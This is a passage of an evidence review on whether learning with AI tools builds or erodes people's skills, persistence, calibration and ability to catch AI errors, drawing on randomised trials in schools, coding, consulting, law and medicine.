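A reviewer needs to be able to debug code as well as read it. Reading shows what the code does, but finding a fault also requires thinking of what the code should do and doesn't. Faulty code from an AI often looks as tidy as the rest. An experienced programmer checks Trio code for a missing "await" because they have probably spent hours tracking one down. Someone who has only seen the finished version has less idea where to look.

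Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and grouped the AI users by how they worked. Four developers repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check their code. They averaged 24% on the quiz, the lowest of any group, and took the longest, at 31 minutes. They encountered errors, but the AI diagnosed them, as in the last column of the table. Seven others asked only conceptual questions and fixed their many errors themselves. They averaged 65%, about the same as the developers without AI. The groups are very small, and the four may have asked for so much help because they were already struggling.

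Most of the junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) said that learning through AI tends to be shallower than learning by reading, research, and trial and error.

Shen and Tamkin struggled to keep their comparison group from using AI. In two early pilots, between a quarter and a third of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. The researchers moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Anyone who wants an independent baseline from people trained without AI will face the same problem for years rather than an hour.

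### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 adults recruited online. Participants practised with or without OpenAI's GPT-5, then did three more problems alone, and they could skip any problem. The researchers gave the assistant every problem and its solution in advance, so participants who asked for an answer got a correct one, which removes the main complication of the Turkish trial.

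| Experiment (people analysed) | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions (305) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated (585) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension (168) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row overstates the loss. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with the AI could meet that cutoff by copying its answers. The rule removed 43 of 163 people from the group without AI and only 6 of 191 from the group with it, so the comparison group lost its weakest members. When they repeated the experiment, they screened everyone beforehand with an unaided test, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. The smaller figure is the better estimate for fractions.

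It is also unclear how much of this is about learning. The participants were adults, and most had presumably learned fractions at school, so 15 minutes with an AI can't have stopped them from acquiring the skill. Their pay also didn't depend on how many problems they solved. In each row, the gap in skipping is about half as large as the gap in solving, which suggests that part of the loss came from being less willing to try, though the skipping gap in the second row could be chance. Liu and colleagues propose that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so unaided work feels harder than before.

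A loss of persistence would still matter to a reviewer, who may need ten minutes to check an answer the AI produced in seconds. But Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so their results can't distinguish a drop in effort that might wear off overnight from a missing skill, which rest wouldn't restore.

### Knowing when an answer deserves doubt

Deciding which answers to verify depends on calibration, the match between how sure people feel and how often they are right. A well-calibrated person who feels 80% sure is right about 80% of the time.

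People become calibrated by committing to an answer, noticing how sure they feel, and finding out whether they were right. A trainee doctor who does this for a year might learn that they are usually right about chest infections and often wrong about rashes. If the AI always answers first, the trainee never commits to an answer, so they learn nothing about their own judgment from the outcome. Seeing many AI answers without outcomes mostly makes the trainee more used to them. The trainee could still learn how reliable the AI is, but only if they find out the outcome and remember what the AI suggested.

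The evidence on whether learners notice what they are missing is mixed. In the Turkish trial, the GPT Base students did not think they had learned less, and the GPT Tutor students thought they had done better on the exam when they had not. By contrast, developers who used AI in the Trio experiment rated their own learning lower than those without it did, and some said they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding. They were working professionals who had learned other libraries before, which may have given them a standard for comparison that students who have always had AI might lack. A junior developer in *Verification-Conditioned Use* described the uncertainty: "sometimes it feels like, without AI, you wouldn't be doing so well."

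*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) describes a more direct way to measure this. Participants practise fractions, with or without an AI, and then predict how many of six problems they will solve alone. The difference between their prediction and their score shows how well they know their own ability.

*GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, also provides randomised evidence about people's judgment of the AI itself. It reports a "reskilling" trial at Boston Consulting Group in spring 2024, in which consultants without technical jobs each attempted two of three data science tasks, with 90 minutes for each. One group had GPT-4 and training in using it, while the other had training in using Google and programmers' websites. The researchers designed the tasks so that GPT-4 would get them wrong on its own.

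Among the 487 consultants who finished, those with GPT-4 scored 49 percentage points higher on the coding task, 20 higher on statistics and 18 higher on prediction. Despite this much better work, they did no better than the others on five technical questions that they then answered without AI. They showed no gain in knowledge from using GPT-4, but no loss either. Five questions are a limited test, and many consultants must have already known the answer to one of them, which asked for the chance of getting three heads in three coin tosses.

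Before and after the tasks, Wiles and colleagues also asked the consultants how likely GPT-4 was to answer various questions correctly. The two groups started out about equally confident. Four of the questions were ones GPT-4 could not answer, such as finding the best next move in a game of tic-tac-toe. After up to three hours on tasks that GPT-4 could not do alone, the consultants who had used it rated its chances on those four questions 5 to 10 points higher than the others did. Because the researchers decided who used GPT-4, using it probably caused the difference. This may be because a wrong answer looks much like a right one to somebody who can't do the task. But the questions had little to do with the consultants' tasks, so the effect may not carry over to doubts about a particular piece of work.

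### Researchers assigned the AI, and learners chose how to use it

None of these trials establishes that people who delegate to AI learn less than people who ask it for explanations, though many accounts of the trials conclude this and it may well be true. Fan distinguishes the interface that researchers assign from the thinking that learners then do themselves. For example, one student can read a tutor's hints passively, while another can check every line of a finished answer.

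| Trial | AI | Time with AI | What the researchers assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | GPT-4 | Part of four 90-minute sessions | No AI, plain chatbot or hint-giving tutor |
| Shen and Tamkin | GPT-4o | Up to 35 minutes | AI or no AI |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5 | Under 15 minutes | AI or no AI |
| Wiles and colleagues | GPT-4 | Up to 3 hours | AI with training, or other training |
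| Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* | Simulated | 20 minutes | No AI, cheap help or expensive help |

The repeated fractions experiment shows why the difference matters. Of the people with the AI, 61% said they had mainly used it to get answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems alone. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%. The 12% who said they had not used the AI at all solved 89%, compared with 77% in the group that never had it. Since both of these groups had practised without AI, the people who ignored it were probably better at fractions or more interested in them. If so, the people who asked for answers were probably weaker or less interested to begin with and would have scored lower anyway, so their lower score is not strong evidence against asking for answers. The groups did not differ detectably on the test beforehand,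 but that test had only three easy problems.

In the proof-learning study, students with less confidence in their ability sent the chatbot more messages, and students who sent more messages scored lower on the next exam. Relying on the chatbot may have lowered their scores, or struggling students may have sent more messages because they needed more help.

Wu and colleagues came closest to changing how much people used the AI. They had 124 adults solve logic puzzles in which five clues fix the order of six objects. During the middle 20 minutes, some participants could press a button to reveal the correct position of one object. Each puzzle was worth one point, and each request lost them 0.1 or 0.18 points, depending on their group. Varying the penalty is a clever design because it changes how often people ask for help without letting the keener ones choose their own group.

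The results were weak, however. Between the first and last phases, which everyone did without help, participants who never had access to the AI sped up by 1.95 correct placements a minute, compared with 1.66 for those with expensive help and 1.32 for those with cheap help. This order is consistent with help displacing learning, but the differences could easily be due to chance, and final accuracy was the same in all three groups. About 40% of participants who could ask for help never did, which would dilute any effect.

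Wu and colleagues found that participants who worked alone for longer before asking for help improved more, while the number of requests made no difference once the researchers adjusted for initial ability. However, the researchers did not assign how long participants worked alone, so the extra time may not have caused the improvement, and the interval around the estimate only just excludes zero.

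A school choosing between two chatbots can rely on the comparison between GPT Base and GPT Tutor, because Bastani and colleagues assigned students an interface and measured the results. A school that hands out an ordinary chatbot and tells students to ask only for explanations is relying on weaker evidence. To test that advice, researchers would have to assign some students to follow it and check that they did.

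### What an hour with an older model can show

All five trials in the table tested people within the same session, so they show what learners missed that day. Few trials test people after a longer delay. In a 120-person trial by Barcaui, cited by Fan, participants who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. But Fan also cites a trial by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised unaided scores, and most of the gain lasted a week. No trial has followed anyone through years of training. The losses could build up, or students could learn to use the tools better.

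GPT-4 got half of the Turkish school's problems wrong in 2023, but a current model would get very few wrong. Students who copy from it would hand in better work but have fewer errors to catch and less reason to look for any. The developers in Shen and Tamkin's study had to type questions into a chat window and transfer the code themselves. Today's coding agents can write a program, run it and fix its errors before the developer sees it, which removes all five steps. Shen and Tamkin expect such tools to impair learning more than their assistant did, but they have not tested this.

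None of these trials measured how many known errors people caught in AI output weeks after training. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) likewise argues that no existing study can substitute for a delayed test of verification. The debugging questions in the Trio quiz come closest, but the developers answered them within minutes of finishing the tasks.

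## When AI tutoring builds skill that lasts without it

In several randomised trials, learners who had used an AI later did better without it than learners who hadn't used one, and in one trial the gain was still there a week later. Some of these studies are larger and much longer than the ones that found losses. Most of the gains are modest, though, and most come from settings where someone controlled when and how learners used the AI.

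### How a hint-giving tutor works

The same AI model can be set up to give answers or to tutor with hints. Suppose a student adds 1/2 and 1/3 and gets 2/5. A tutor that gives hints waits for this attempt before it helps. It then works out that adding the tops and the bottoms separately would produce 2/5. Next it gives the smallest hint that might be enough, perhaps by asking whether 2/5 is more or less than the 1/2 the student started with. A student who notices that the total has shrunk has found the error without being told. If that doesn't work, the tutor tries a bigger hint, such as asking how many sixths make a half. Finally it sets a new sum, such as 1/4 plus 1/5, without hints, because a student who can follow hints to a right answer may not be able to reach it alone.

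So the student still makes the attempt, sees the error, and does most of the diagnosis and correction. The hard part is deciding how much the hint should reveal, which is another case of the assistance dilemma.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025) tested such a tutor on 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools. Eedi runs a mathematics platform, and LearnLM is a model with extra training for teaching. When students got the first question of a unit wrong, some received a pre-written hint and others chatted with a tutor. For each chat, the platform chose at random between a human tutor and LearnLM. LearnLM's prompt included the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it, so Eedi had already done much of the diagnosis.

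A human tutor read every message that LearnLM drafted and could rewrite it before it went out. The tutors sent 74% of the drafts unchanged. The most common reason for editing was pacing (44% of edits), because LearnLM often kept asking questions after the student had lost patience. Some students already had the right answer and wanted to move on.

| Students who succeeded | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, supervised |
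|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| At least one question after the help | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the best test of learning, because students answered that question before getting any help with it. LearnLM's 10-point advantage over written hints is solid. Its 5.5-point advantage over human tutors is less certain, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +12.4, but it was at least not much worse. The trial tested an AI and an expert working together, since the supervisors stepped in about a quarter of the time. Because a student could get a human in one chat and LearnLM in the next, the trial can't show the effect of months with either.

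### Hint-giving tutors in ordinary lessons

The largest gain comes from a physics course at Harvard. As Oreopoulos and Low (2026) recount in *One Click Away*, Kestin and colleagues (2025) gave undergraduates two lessons in random order, one in a well-designed active-learning class and one through an AI tutor built for the course. Tests straight after the lessons showed that students learned roughly twice as much from the AI lesson. Live in the Future gives the difference as 0.73 to 1.3 standard deviations among 194 students, who also spent less time on the AI lesson (49 minutes against 60). (A standard deviation measures how spread out scores are, and a gain of 0.25 moves a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile.) The result is impressive because the AI lesson was compared with good teaching. But each student had only one AI lesson, and an immediate test can't show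 how much of the learning lasted.

*Teaching with Gemini* (Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI, 2026) reports a longer trial with 1,763 students in 48 classrooms in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, half the classrooms used Guided Learning, Gemini's tutoring mode, in two of their four weekly mathematics lessons. The teacher introduced each lesson, students worked in pairs at one device, and the class then discussed what they had learned. About 76% of Gemini's messages contained a guiding question, and only 2% gave a direct solution.

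An outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and ran the tests. Students in the Guided Learning classrooms finished 0.26 standard deviations ahead of the others, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.49. The benefit was larger for students who were already good at mathematics. By the paper's estimate, a student who started one standard deviation below average would gain only about 0.06 standard deviations. The trial can't separate the effect of Gemini from the effects of the pair work and the discussions, although teachers in both groups received the same training.

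Oreopoulos and Low ran what they believe is the largest and longest trial of an AI tutor in state schools, at 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, over two school years. Within each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy, an online practice platform, during daily remedial mathematics sessions. The platform included Khanmigo, an AI tutor that asks students questions and doesn't give them the answers. The other grades had their usual remedial lessons, which often included other practice software.

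Grade levels with Khanmigo gained about 0.06 standard deviations over a school year, and about 0.08 in the second year. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan, the platform's founder, prefers 0.14, the estimated effect of taking part for a full year. Schools can reasonably consider that figure, since many students left the sessions as they improved. But it is the effect of the whole programme, and Oreopoulos and Low found that the gains were about what Khan Academy produces without AI.

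One likely reason is that students hardly used the tutor. Although 96% tried it at least once, the median student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Khan Academy has since redesigned the software so that Khanmigo starts automatically during practice.

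*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) better isolated the tutor's effect. In March 2026, more than 6,000 middle-school students in the same district spent one lesson on NUMI, a platform with videos, practice problems, feedback and worked solutions. The researchers randomly gave some students an AI tutor as well. Separately, they applied a "mastery" rule to some students, which required three correct answers in a row before moving on.

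Students with the tutor worked more slowly, but after a mistake they were more likely to get the next attempt right. A week later, among students under the mastery rule, those who had the tutor scored about three percentage points higher on the first type of question they had practised. They did no better on a topic they hadn't practised. The three-point gain could be due to chance. It is about as large as the effect of practising the topic at all, which was small after one lesson.

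The mastery rule raised the share of students who got three answers in a row right during practice by 28.7 percentage points, but it produced no clear gain when students worked without the tutor a week later. A school that judged NUMI by its practice records would have thought the rule was a great success.

### Undergraduates who used ordinary ChatGPT

Some learners have benefited from a chatbot that would have done the work for them if asked. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 210 students at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing and write a 500-word essay on it. Half could use any AI tool, including a ChatGPT account already open on their screen. The rest had Google, Wikipedia and the college library's website. Everyone then took a short test, and about a week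 later took a longer test and wrote a second essay, all without AI.

The students with access to AI scored 6.3 percentage points higher on the first test than the others, who averaged 56.3%. The gap was 0.25 standard deviations, and a week later it was 0.27 standard deviations, with no sign of fading. About 31% of the AI group never used AI. If access made no difference to them, the gain among those who did use it was about 0.36 standard deviations.

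Most of these students used ChatGPT to learn. In the AI group, 44% had it explain difficult concepts, 23% had it summarise readings and only 16% had it draft responses. They spent 10% less time drafting than the others and more time reading and searching for information. They also had a reason to learn, since every correct test answer earned a ticket in a lottery for $100 prizes.

The students who had used AI while learning also broke the rules more often during the test. Contractor and Reyes had proctors in the room, but cheating could still account for some of the immediate gain.

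The benefit may also have depended on what students asked the AI for. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues from Stanford's AI Hub for Education, describes a further analysis of the same trial. Students who mainly had AI draft their essays wrote better essays with it, but lost that advantage on the essay they wrote alone. As in the fractions experiments, students chose how to use the AI, so this comparison can't establish that drafting caused the difference.

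### Law students who read with AI and then wrote without it

The trial closest to professional work took place at the University of Minnesota in autumn 2025. Four law professors there, Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz, recruited about 100 second- and third-year students, according to the law school's *Research Insights*. The students played junior lawyers working on an unfamiliar problem about legal restrictions that stay attached to personal property. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a commentator who gave feedback on a draft of the paper, describes the students' four tasks.

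| Task | Time | AI-first group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combine five legal sources into one rule | 75 minutes | AI | No AI |
| Answer six questions, closed book | 10 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Apply the rule to a client's case in a memo | 60 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Revise that memo | 20 minutes | AI | AI |

For the first task, the AI-first group uploaded the sources to Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked it for the rule. The professors also told these students to read the sources, check the output against them and ask about anything unclear. The professors had preregistered their prediction that these students would write better summaries but then struggle with the client's case, because they would have absorbed less.

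They were wrong about the second part. The AI-first group's summaries were 50% to 70% better, and their memos on the client's case were also better, even though nobody had AI for that task. In *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, an American Arbitration Association interview, Schwarcz says the memo advantage disappears once the analysis controls for the quality of the earlier summary. He thinks AI helped the students understand the law, and they then applied that understanding to the memo.

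That is plausible, but there's another explanation. According to Midwest Frontier AI, students could consult their own summary while they wrote the memo. The AI-first group had much better summaries, so a student who had understood nothing extra could still have written a better memo by following theirs. This would also make the advantage disappear once the analysis accounted for the quality of the summary. The closed-book questions are a better test of what students had understood. The professors report that AI did not reduce comprehension on those questions, which is still good evidence against their original fear, but the gain they emphasise is on the memo.

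On their own, the students only had to apply a rule that AI had helped them find. Nobody asked them to find the next rule from five new sources without AI, which is the skill a reviewer needs to check an AI's legal summary. Schwarcz makes a similar distinction in teaching contract law. He expects students to forget most of the law he teaches, and cares more that they learn how to learn law. He says there is no data yet on whether regular AI use harms this ability, and he bans AI for his own first-year students.

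In the revision task, students with weak memos improved them with Gemini's help, but many of those with strong memos made them slightly worse. Schwarcz suspects that these students were tired and rushed after almost three hours and accepted wording changes that blurred their meaning. It's hard to know how much of this the AI caused, because no group revised without it. Grades are noisy, so unusually high or low marks would tend to move toward the average on a second grading even if nobody had changed the memos.

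If the effect is real, it is a warning for reviewers, because being able to reach an independent view doesn't help much if people give it up when they are tired. These students worked through the case and wrote down their own view before they saw the AI's suggestions, which is the order that best protects unaided judgment, but they still made good work worse by following those suggestions.

### Why some trials find gains and others find losses

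A newer trial adds to the evidence of harm. In autumn 2025 the University of Maryland randomly chose 15 of 30 professors to add an AI assistant to their courses, as Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results*. According to *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, which covers 2,379 undergraduates, access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and activity on the course website by 0.90. Grades don't cleanly measure what students can do unaided, because they can include coursework, and with so few professors, differences in how strictly they marked could have affected the result. But the fall in grades is as large as most of the gains in the other trials, and the university was considering the tool for all 40,000 of its students.

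| Trial | What the AI did | Compared with | Last test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Eedi | Hints after a mistake, checked by a tutor | Human tutor | Next topic | +5.5 points |
| Google and Fab AI | Guiding questions in class | Usual lessons | End of the trial | +0.26 SD |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Hints, which few students asked for | Usual remedial lessons | Every term | +0.06 to 0.08 SD a year |
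| Oreopoulos and colleagues | Hints, with the mastery rule | Same platform and rule, no AI | A week later | +3 points on practised work |
| Contractor and Reyes | Mostly explanations | Search engine and library | A week later | +0.27 SD |
| University of Minnesota Law School | First summary of the law | Reading unaided | Same day | Better memos |
| Bastani and colleagues, plain chatbot | Answers to practice problems | Notes and textbook | Same session | 17% lower |
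| *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* | Help throughout a course | Same courses, no AI | End of term | −0.37 SD in grades |

The task probably explains much of the split. In Turkey, the chatbot solved the kind of problem that students then had to solve in the exam. At Middlebury, ChatGPT mostly explained facts and ideas, which the test then covered. In Minnesota, Gemini helped students find the rule that they later had to apply in a memo. AI seems to do most harm when it takes over the step that the learner later has to do alone, and to help when it supplies something the learner needs for that step. Walker and colleagues similarly conclude from 52 papers that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand new material than when it produces work for them, although neither use consistently improves learning.

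This pattern is an after-the-fact explanation of the results, and no trial has tested it by varying only the task. It fits the Trio experiment less well, because developers who had an AI to write code scored lower on a quiz that didn't require them to write any.

Whether AI tutoring helps students learn depends less on the interface than people often assume. Ordinary chatbots helped at Middlebury but did harm in the Turkish trial. A tutor that gave only hints avoided that harm in the same trial but didn't improve exam scores. Hints seem safer than answers for practising a procedure, but a school can't count on a tutor to improve learning just because it withholds answers.

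Incentives could explain some of the difference between the two chatbot trials. The Turkish students' practice counted towards their grades, so copying an answer could help their grades immediately. The Middlebury students earned lottery tickets for what they could answer without AI. NUMI's mastery rule was another attempt to make students want to understand the help they got, and NUMI's most encouraging result came from combining the rule with the tutor. That evidence is still weak, but a school could try the idea at little cost.

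The studies also differ in how closely students were supervised. The Middlebury and Minnesota students used AI for a set time in a controlled experiment, and in Sierra Leone a teacher planned each lesson. The Maryland students could use their assistant for a whole term, and the fall in activity on the course website suggests that some used it in place of the course. If supervision explains the difference in results, the positive trials are a poor guide to how an AI-trained cohort will do, because those students have AI on their phones all the time.

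The Turkish and Trio trials found losses straight away, and the gain at Middlebury lasted a week, so the delay before the test doesn't explain why some trials were negative. But Barcaui's trial found a loss after 45 days, and nobody has yet found a gain after a comparable delay, which limits how far anyone can rely on the gains. Walker and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't show whether AI tools produce long-term gains in learning.

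The comparison group affects the size of the gains. Gemini's classrooms in Sierra Leone were compared with ordinary lessons in a country short of qualified teachers, while NUMI's tutor was compared with a platform that already gave feedback and worked solutions. A small gain over such a platform may reflect the platform's quality as much as the tutor's weakness. The Harvard trial is the exception, since it found a very large gain even against a strong comparison group.

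### A higher score can hide more shared mistakes

A good AI tutor can lower a learner's error rate, but none of these trials were designed to measure ρ, the correlation between the learner's errors and the AI's. They measure how many questions learners get right, without checking whether the AI gets wrong the same questions that learners miss.

Some of the trials came close. Contractor and Reyes found that the AI group's essays resembled each other no more than the other students' did. That is mildly reassuring, but two students can repeat the same false claim in different words. Because Eedi's questions are multiple choice and its hints are specific to each mistake, its records could show which misconceptions students kept, but the trial reports only success rates. In Sierra Leone, the researchers had more than 113,000 messages between students and Gemini but could not match them to individual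 test results because students shared devices. Bastani and colleagues' problem-by-problem comparison came closest, but their students took each exam in the same session as the practice.

Better scores can't replace this measurement. Like the third of the hypothetical hospital reviewers, a learner can make fewer mistakes overall and still miss more of the AI's. A small increase in overlap could cancel a typical gain. Suppose the Middlebury questions were cases for review, and the AI under review was wrong on 5% of them. If the students' errors were independent of the AI's, the gain of 6.3 percentage points would let them catch about six more of every 100 AI errors. A rise in ρ from zero to just 0.03 would cancel that gain. Nobody knows whether learning from ChatGPT raises ρ by that much. It could even lower ρ, if a tutor's questions teach students to reason for themselves.

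More or larger trials of the same kind won't settle this if they keep using questions that the AI gets right, because students can't share mistakes that the tutor doesn't make. Current models make very few mistakes in school mathematics, so researchers would have to include cases that the tutor is known to get wrong and record which wrong answers learners give.

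## How AI's mistakes and choice of examples shape what a learner knows

A learner can take on an AI's blind spots when the AI says something false, or when it says only true things but keeps choosing the same kinds of examples, so the learner never finds out what they leave out. Either way, the learner becomes more likely to go wrong where the AI does, so ρ rises. Several experiments show people picking up false answers from an AI, though only within a single session. The evidence on skewed examples is more scattered, but that problem may matter more in the long run, because a model can stop making factual errors and still choose narrow examples.

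### Errors that stay when the AI is gone

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked people to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture was a grid of dark and light cells, and a patient had the disease if dark cells outnumbered light ones. (For half the participants, the colours were reversed.) Everyone had to pass a practice round first. Some people then worked with a simulated AI that labelled each picture positive or negative. In the first two experiments, it labelled 50 of the 60 pictures correctly, and the ten it got wrong were all the ones with 40% dark cells.

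The table gives the share of those 40% pictures that people got wrong.

| Experiment | Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second (199 people) | AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Second | Alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Third (197 people) | AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Third | Alone, then AI | 7% | 37% |

In the second experiment, people who had used the AI still got 18% of these pictures wrong after the researchers switched it off, compared with 5% for people who had never used it. The error also spread to five new pictures that the AI had never labelled. These had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so neither answer was right. People who had used the AI put an average of 2.9 of the five in the category it had wrongly given the 40% pictures, compared with 2.2 for the others.

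These error rates allow a rough estimate of ρ. In the second phase, 20 pictures had a right answer, and the AI would have got five of them wrong. Solving the earlier formula for ρ gives about 0.12 for people who had never used the AI and about 0.30 for people who had. If they reviewed this AI's answers, the first group would catch 95% of its errors and the second would catch 82%.

Vicente and Matute offer two explanations for the errors. People may have been slow to pay attention again once they had to work alone, or they may have learned a new rule from the AI's labels. The second explanation seems to fit the errors better. Pictures with 60% dark cells are nearly as hard as those with 40%, so inattentive people should have got many of both wrong, but people who had used the AI got only about 2% of the 60% pictures wrong.

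Noticing the AI's mistakes did not reliably protect people. In the second experiment, 58% of those who used the AI said they had seen errors in its advice, and in the third, 81% of all participants said the same.

Vicente and Matute's experiments don't support their claim that AI bias can influence people "in the long term", because the unassisted phase followed in the same session and the effect might have faded by the next morning. A trainee on a ward would also sometimes get a biopsy result that contradicts the AI. But these participants had already learned the correct rule and shown that they could apply it. A student who learns a subject from an AI may have no such rule to check its answers against.

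### Answering first does not stop the drift

Practising alone first did not make people better at resisting the AI, although Vicente and Matute had expected it to. These people could do the task on their own, getting only 7% of the 40% pictures wrong, but they didn't keep doing it once they had the AI's labels in front of them, and their error rate rose to 37% (last row of the table).

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested something close to a possible safeguard, in which reviewers commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. Participants saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the group looked more sad or more happy. They then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. The AI had learned from slightly biased human judgments and had exaggerated the bias, so it called about 65% of the groups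 sad when 50% were.

Before working with the AI, participants called 49.9% of the groups sad. By the last block with the AI, they called 61.4% sad in their first answers. They gave those answers before the AI's answer appeared, so they can't have been copying it on that trial. They had learned its general bias toward "sad" over 300 trials. Participants who saw other people's answers didn't shift in this way, partly because those answers were less biased.

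This limits how much judging first helps a reviewer. It keeps the AI's answer on the current case from influencing the reviewer, but the reviewer has still seen its answers on the previous few hundred cases. A hospital that measured a reviewer's ρ at hiring might find a higher one later, even if the reviewer always judged first.

People also misjudge how much an AI has changed them. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, 120 people estimated what share of a set of dots was moving to the right. They worked in turn with an accurate algorithm, one that always overestimated, and one that made random errors. They thought the accurate one had influenced them most, but the overestimating one had shifted their judgments just as much.

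The accurate algorithm did make people better at the task, reducing their average error from 15.0 percentage points to 13.5, again in answers they gave before seeing the algorithm's. Glickman and Sharot point out that learning from a system one believes to be superior can be rational. But people who learn this way also pick up the system's errors, and they may not be able to tell when it is wrong.

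### Medical students and convincing wrong explanations

*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (2026), by Teng, Tan and colleagues, used realistic medical questions rather than dots and tissue grids. The researchers gave 111 medical students, who had not yet begun their main hospital rotations, 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US licensing exam. A third of the students had no explanations, a third had correct AI explanations and a third had misleading ones that the researchers had designed to sound plausible. Many of the misleading explanations started from true premises.

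Solan (2026), in *Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy*, gives the results.

| | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Wrong answers that matched the misleading explanation's choice | 25% | 30% | 70% |
| Average confidence (out of 3) | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |

Multiplying the first two rows together shows that students given misleading explanations chose the option the explanation argued for on about 64% of questions, compared with about 20% for students without explanations. A reviewer who makes this kind of error agrees with the AI, so nobody checks the answer again.

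Students' confidence rose by about the same amount whether the explanation was right or wrong. With misleading explanations, they were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, so their doubts would not have helped them decide what to look up.

The trial is less convincing support for Teng and colleagues' conclusion that AI explanations do more harm than good. Oddly, students followed wrong explanations on most questions but got only 23% right when they had correct ones. Perhaps the correct explanations pointed less clearly to one option. The questions were also very hard for this group, since 21% is about what guessing among five options would produce. Because the students read the explanations while they answered, the trial measures how readily they follow a wrong explanation. It can't show whether they would repeat the mistake a week later, which is what mis-skilling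 requires.

More experienced people may be harder to mislead. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes an experiment in which wrong AI diagnoses with fluent explanations lowered laypeople's accuracy by about 21%, while physicians' accuracy held steady. This is reassuring about the physicians who review AI output today, but doctors who train with AI may not develop the same resistance.

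*Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) describes a much longer study, in which Xin and colleagues followed 372 senior medical students who used AI tools under supervision during 12 months of hospital rotations. Students who engaged more with the tools later reported knowing more about AI, and students who reported knowing more also reported better critical thinking. Ong and colleagues suggest that supervision might explain why this result looks so much better than that of the trial by Teng and colleagues. That may be right, but the students rated themselves, and a student who had confidently learned an AI's mistake would have no reason to report a problem.

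### Telling people that the AI makes mistakes

Warning people that the AI makes mistakes is the easiest protection to provide, and it seems to help a little. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, repeated the tissue task with 175 students. They told one group that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told another that 80% were correct, and gave a third no figures. While using the AI, these groups got 13%, 20% and 29% of the biased pictures wrong, respectively. After the AI was turned off, they got 7%, 13% and 19% wrong, though these differences could be due to chance.

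In a second experiment, a general warning about errors and bias reduced the errors people inherited from the AI. In a third, people who had been warned still made more errors than people who worked without the AI.

The group without figures estimated that the AI was wrong 22% of the time. This was closer to the true rate of 17% than either of the other groups' estimates, but its members still followed the AI's bad advice. A person can know roughly how often a system is wrong without knowing which answers to doubt, and a reviewer needs to know which ones to doubt.

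*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a more discouraging result with medical students. The warnings made no meaningful difference to the students' diagnoses, according to a summary of the trial in *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students*, a survey from Saudi Arabia. The students already gave the AI's advice less weight than people usually give to advice in such experiments, so there may have been little trust left to lower. In the Saudi survey, 75% of students acknowledged that language models can produce incorrect information, so telling them again is unlikely to achieve much.

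### Fewer errors to learn, and fewer to practise on

All these experiments used AI systems that were wrong far more often than a good tutor is. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, a UK trial of a supervised maths tutor, the human tutors found only five factual errors in the 3,617 messages LearnLM drafted, about 0.14%. This is a minimum, because the tutors looked for errors only in the 926 messages they had edited or rewritten during the trial, so a mistake in a message sent unchanged would have gone uncounted. Even so, the true rate was probably very low.

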